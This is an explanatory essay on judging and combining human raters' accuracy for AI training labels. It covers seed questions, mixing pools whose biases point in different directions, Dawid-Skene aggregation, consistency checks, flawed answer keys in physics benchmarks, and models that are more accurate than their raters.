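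Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by how closely they resemble the real task. The best come from the same subject and concern results that will appear soon after the test. Questions about known results in a neighbouring subject are a last resort, and Hanea and Nane say that researchers do not yet know how well experts can extend their knowledge to such questions. The form of the question also matters. In a couple of studies, experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how two quantities were related.

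A medical licensing exam would be a poor test for raters of chatbot conversations, even though its answers are well established. It tests recall with multiple-choice questions, whereas raters have to notice what a long reply has left out. A developer could use past cases to build a test closer to the raters' actual task. For a system that warns when hospital patients are deteriorating, candidates could read past patients' records up to a certain hour and predict who would get worse. The developer could then compare their predictions with what happened.

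### Combining pools that err in different directions

Tests can reveal the direction of a pool's errors as well as their size. Suppose each rater's error is the pool's shared bias b plus independent noise with variance σ². The expected squared error of the average of n raters is

b² + σ²/n.

Adding raters reduces only the noise term, as in DellaVigna and Pope's model. In the following invented example, a developer can use three senior experts, twelve front-line raters, or the midpoint between the two groups' averages.

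| Who judges | From bias | From noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three seniors (b = 0.3, σ = 1.0) | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Twelve front-line raters (b = −0.5, σ = 1.2) | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Equal mix of the two averages | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| The same mix if the front-line bias is +0.5 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.27 |

The mix has about a third of the error of the better pool because the seniors rate too high and the front-line raters too low. The developer would need 30 seniors to do as well with seniors alone, and no number of front-line raters could bring their error below 0.25. Averaging all 15 people equally would give an error of 0.21 because the more numerous front-line raters' bias would dominate.

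If both pools aim too high, the mix still has a lower error here, 0.27, than either pool, but only because it has less noise. With hundreds of raters in each pool, almost no noise would remain. The seniors' error would then be 0.09 and the mix's 0.16, so adding the front-line raters would make the result worse. Mixing can also fail when one pool is much less accurate. If at least one pool is unbiased, an equal mix has a larger error than the better pool when the other pool's error is more than three times the better pool's.

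Doctors and nurses shared an optimistic bias about patients with advanced cancer, so raters with different jobs don't always have different biases. A developer with enough seed questions could measure each pool's average error and subtract it, which would make mixing pools less important. Mixing is most useful when the developer suspects biases but can't measure them well.

### Inferring accuracy from agreement

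Seed questions take work to prepare, so developers may try to estimate raters' accuracy without them. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate clinicians' error rates when nobody knew the right answers. Many projects have since used their method to combine labels from crowdworkers.

The method begins with a provisional answer for each item, usually the majority's. Treating these answers as correct, it estimates how often each rater misses a true case or raises a false alarm. It then recalculates the probability of each possible answer, giving more weight to raters with low error rates. It uses these probabilities to update the error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. This works well if most raters are better than chance and make their mistakes independently. It can produce badly wrong results if most raters tend to make the same mistakes.

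In a hypothetical example with a setting like the Chicago study, three students and two local people label 100 posts as aggressive or not. Twenty posts are openly aggressive and 60 are harmless. The other 20 each contain a coded threat, which both local people recognize and all three students miss. Each rater also carelessly mislabels four of the 80 easier posts, and no two raters get the same one wrong.

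The majority labels the coded posts harmless. Measured against those provisional answers, each student has a false-alarm rate of about 4% and each local person one of about 29%. Because the three students appear reliable and the two local people appear prone to false alarms, the method puts the probability that a coded post is aggressive at about 0.04%, even though two of the five raters said it was. It also estimates that the students are right about 96% of posts and the local people about 76%, when in fact the students are right about 76% and the local people about 96%.

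A simple vote would have produced the same wrong labels, but the developer could have seen that the raters were split three to two. The method instead makes the labels look nearly certain and gives the developer a reason to dismiss the two raters who were right.

A few known answers can correct the mistake. Suppose the developer establishes the true meaning of ten of the coded posts and fixes those labels before the first round. This gives the students a high miss rate, and the estimated probability that each of the other ten coded posts is aggressive rises to about 40% after one round and above 90% after four. The known answers must include the kind of post the majority gets wrong, because fixing the labels of ten openly aggressive posts instead would have changed almost nothing.

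### Removing raters who contradict themselves

Another approach is to check whether each rater scores similar requests consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied a dataset in which 100 people had rated requests to an AI system for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. They counted a rater as inconsistent on a pair of similar requests if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to much the same request in different words.

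Removing the most inconsistent raters changed whether the majority judged a request harmful in 18.6% of cases. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average, so inconsistency was not just noise that would average out.

The new labels were not necessarily better. The scale itself may explain some of the link between consistency and high scores, because someone who gives almost everything more than 85 can't contradict herself by 15 points. Removing inconsistent raters might then favour people who rate almost everything as harmful over people who make finer distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues call consistency necessary but not sufficient, since a rater can apply the wrong interpretation every time. The students in the invented example would pass a consistency check while missing every coded threat. It is still unclear whether such filtering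 produces better reward models. When raters are consulted because they have a right to decide, rather than because their judgments are good evidence, removing them also takes away their say.

Still, checking raters' consistency is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They also found that raters' demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little of their inconsistency, so a developer would have to test for it rather than screen for it on an application form.

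### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Some judgments take years to prove right or wrong, so the classical model scores experts on seed questions whose answers will be known sooner. In an example from Hanea and Nane, experts estimate in November 2019 how many European children went unvaccinated from 2015 to 2018. The World Health Organization is due to publish the figures a month later. The experts' scores on these estimates then determine the weights on their forecasts for 2030.

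Weighting raters by tested accuracy may help less the further their judgments reach beyond the time range on which they were tested. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, weighting forecasters by their short-range accuracy would hardly have changed the group's estimates of the risks by 2100.

Other outcomes never become known, as when doctors end a patient's treatment. Analysts faced a similar gap when studying how a parasite would affect an oyster species they had no data on. They used seed questions about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. If there isn't even a similar case to test raters on, a developer has little reason to weight them unequally. It is then safer to count raters equally and draw them from pools that seem likely to err in different directions.

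### Seed questions with wrong answers

All of this testing depends on the answer key, which highly qualified people can get wrong. Experts in theoretical physics supplied 50 unpublished research problems for *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). Most of the problems would take a world expert a day or less. Many of the experts adapted calculations from their own recent papers, so they had both high standing and close contact with the problem.

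Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that when the researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, it appeared to solve nearly 90% of the problems. The researchers showed it the human solutions to the rest and asked where it had gone wrong. It instead pointed out subtle errors in the human solutions. The experts checked their work, found that the model was right and corrected the solutions, which raised its score to 49 out of 50. One of the experts, Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, admitted writing one of the wrong answers. He now has the model check one of his old papers every day and says it nearly always points something out.

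An answer key with such errors would also favor raters who share the field's biases. Suppose five of the 50 seed answers are wrong because experts in the field commonly make those mistakes. A candidate who answers all 50 questions correctly would score 90%, while one who makes the same five mistakes as the experts would score 100%.

Errors of this kind are common in physics tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review six widely used question sets. They classified 308 apparent failures by AI models.

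| Source of the apparent failure | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed question or wrong reference answer | 194 | 63% |
| Correct answer marked wrong | 95 | 31% |
| Mistake by the model | 19 | 6% |

In one case, an automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18. In another, the question didn't specify which of the two usual conventions to use, and they gave energies that differed by a factor of four. In one set written by subject experts, the physicists discarded 86 of 202 questions as flawed.

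These reviews were themselves biased, because for four of the six sets the physicists looked only at questions that the model had failed on every attempt. *TheoPhysEval* likewise describes rechecking solutions that the model's answers had contradicted. Both reviews were unlikely to find mistakes that the model and the key shared. A developer who uses strong candidates' disagreements to find errors in a key should therefore also recheck a random sample of the questions on which the candidates and the key agreed. The reviewer shouldn't know whether an answer came from the key, a model or a candidate, since knowing the source could sway the verdict.

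### Models that are more accurate than their raters

Sometimes the answer key is right but the raters are much less accurate than the model. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

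If a developer used these physicians' diagnoses as labels for the hard cases, training the system to match them would mostly penalize correct answers. When a physician and the system disagreed and one of them was right, it would be the system at least 79% of the time, however their mistakes overlapped. A majority vote among similar physicians might not help, because most of them could well be wrong on cases this hard.

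Specialists, who would normally see such cases, would probably have done better than generalists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes and that a hospital study is planned. Someone has already recorded the relevant findings in a simulated case, but people close to the patient still have to notice them on a real ward, even if the system then makes the better diagnosis.

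Raters can also check reasoning that they couldn't have produced. The physicists needed GPT-6 Astra to find the errors in their solutions, but could confirm those errors once they knew where to look. Some of the weaker models made mistakes that Chandra and colleagues say would have been obvious to an expert. In a problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, for example, two of them used formulas that hold only in five dimensions. Finding faults is a different skill from solving problems, so it needs its own seed questions. A developer could plant known errors in otherwise correct answers, mix in answers without errors, and count the errors each rater finds and the false alarms each one raises.
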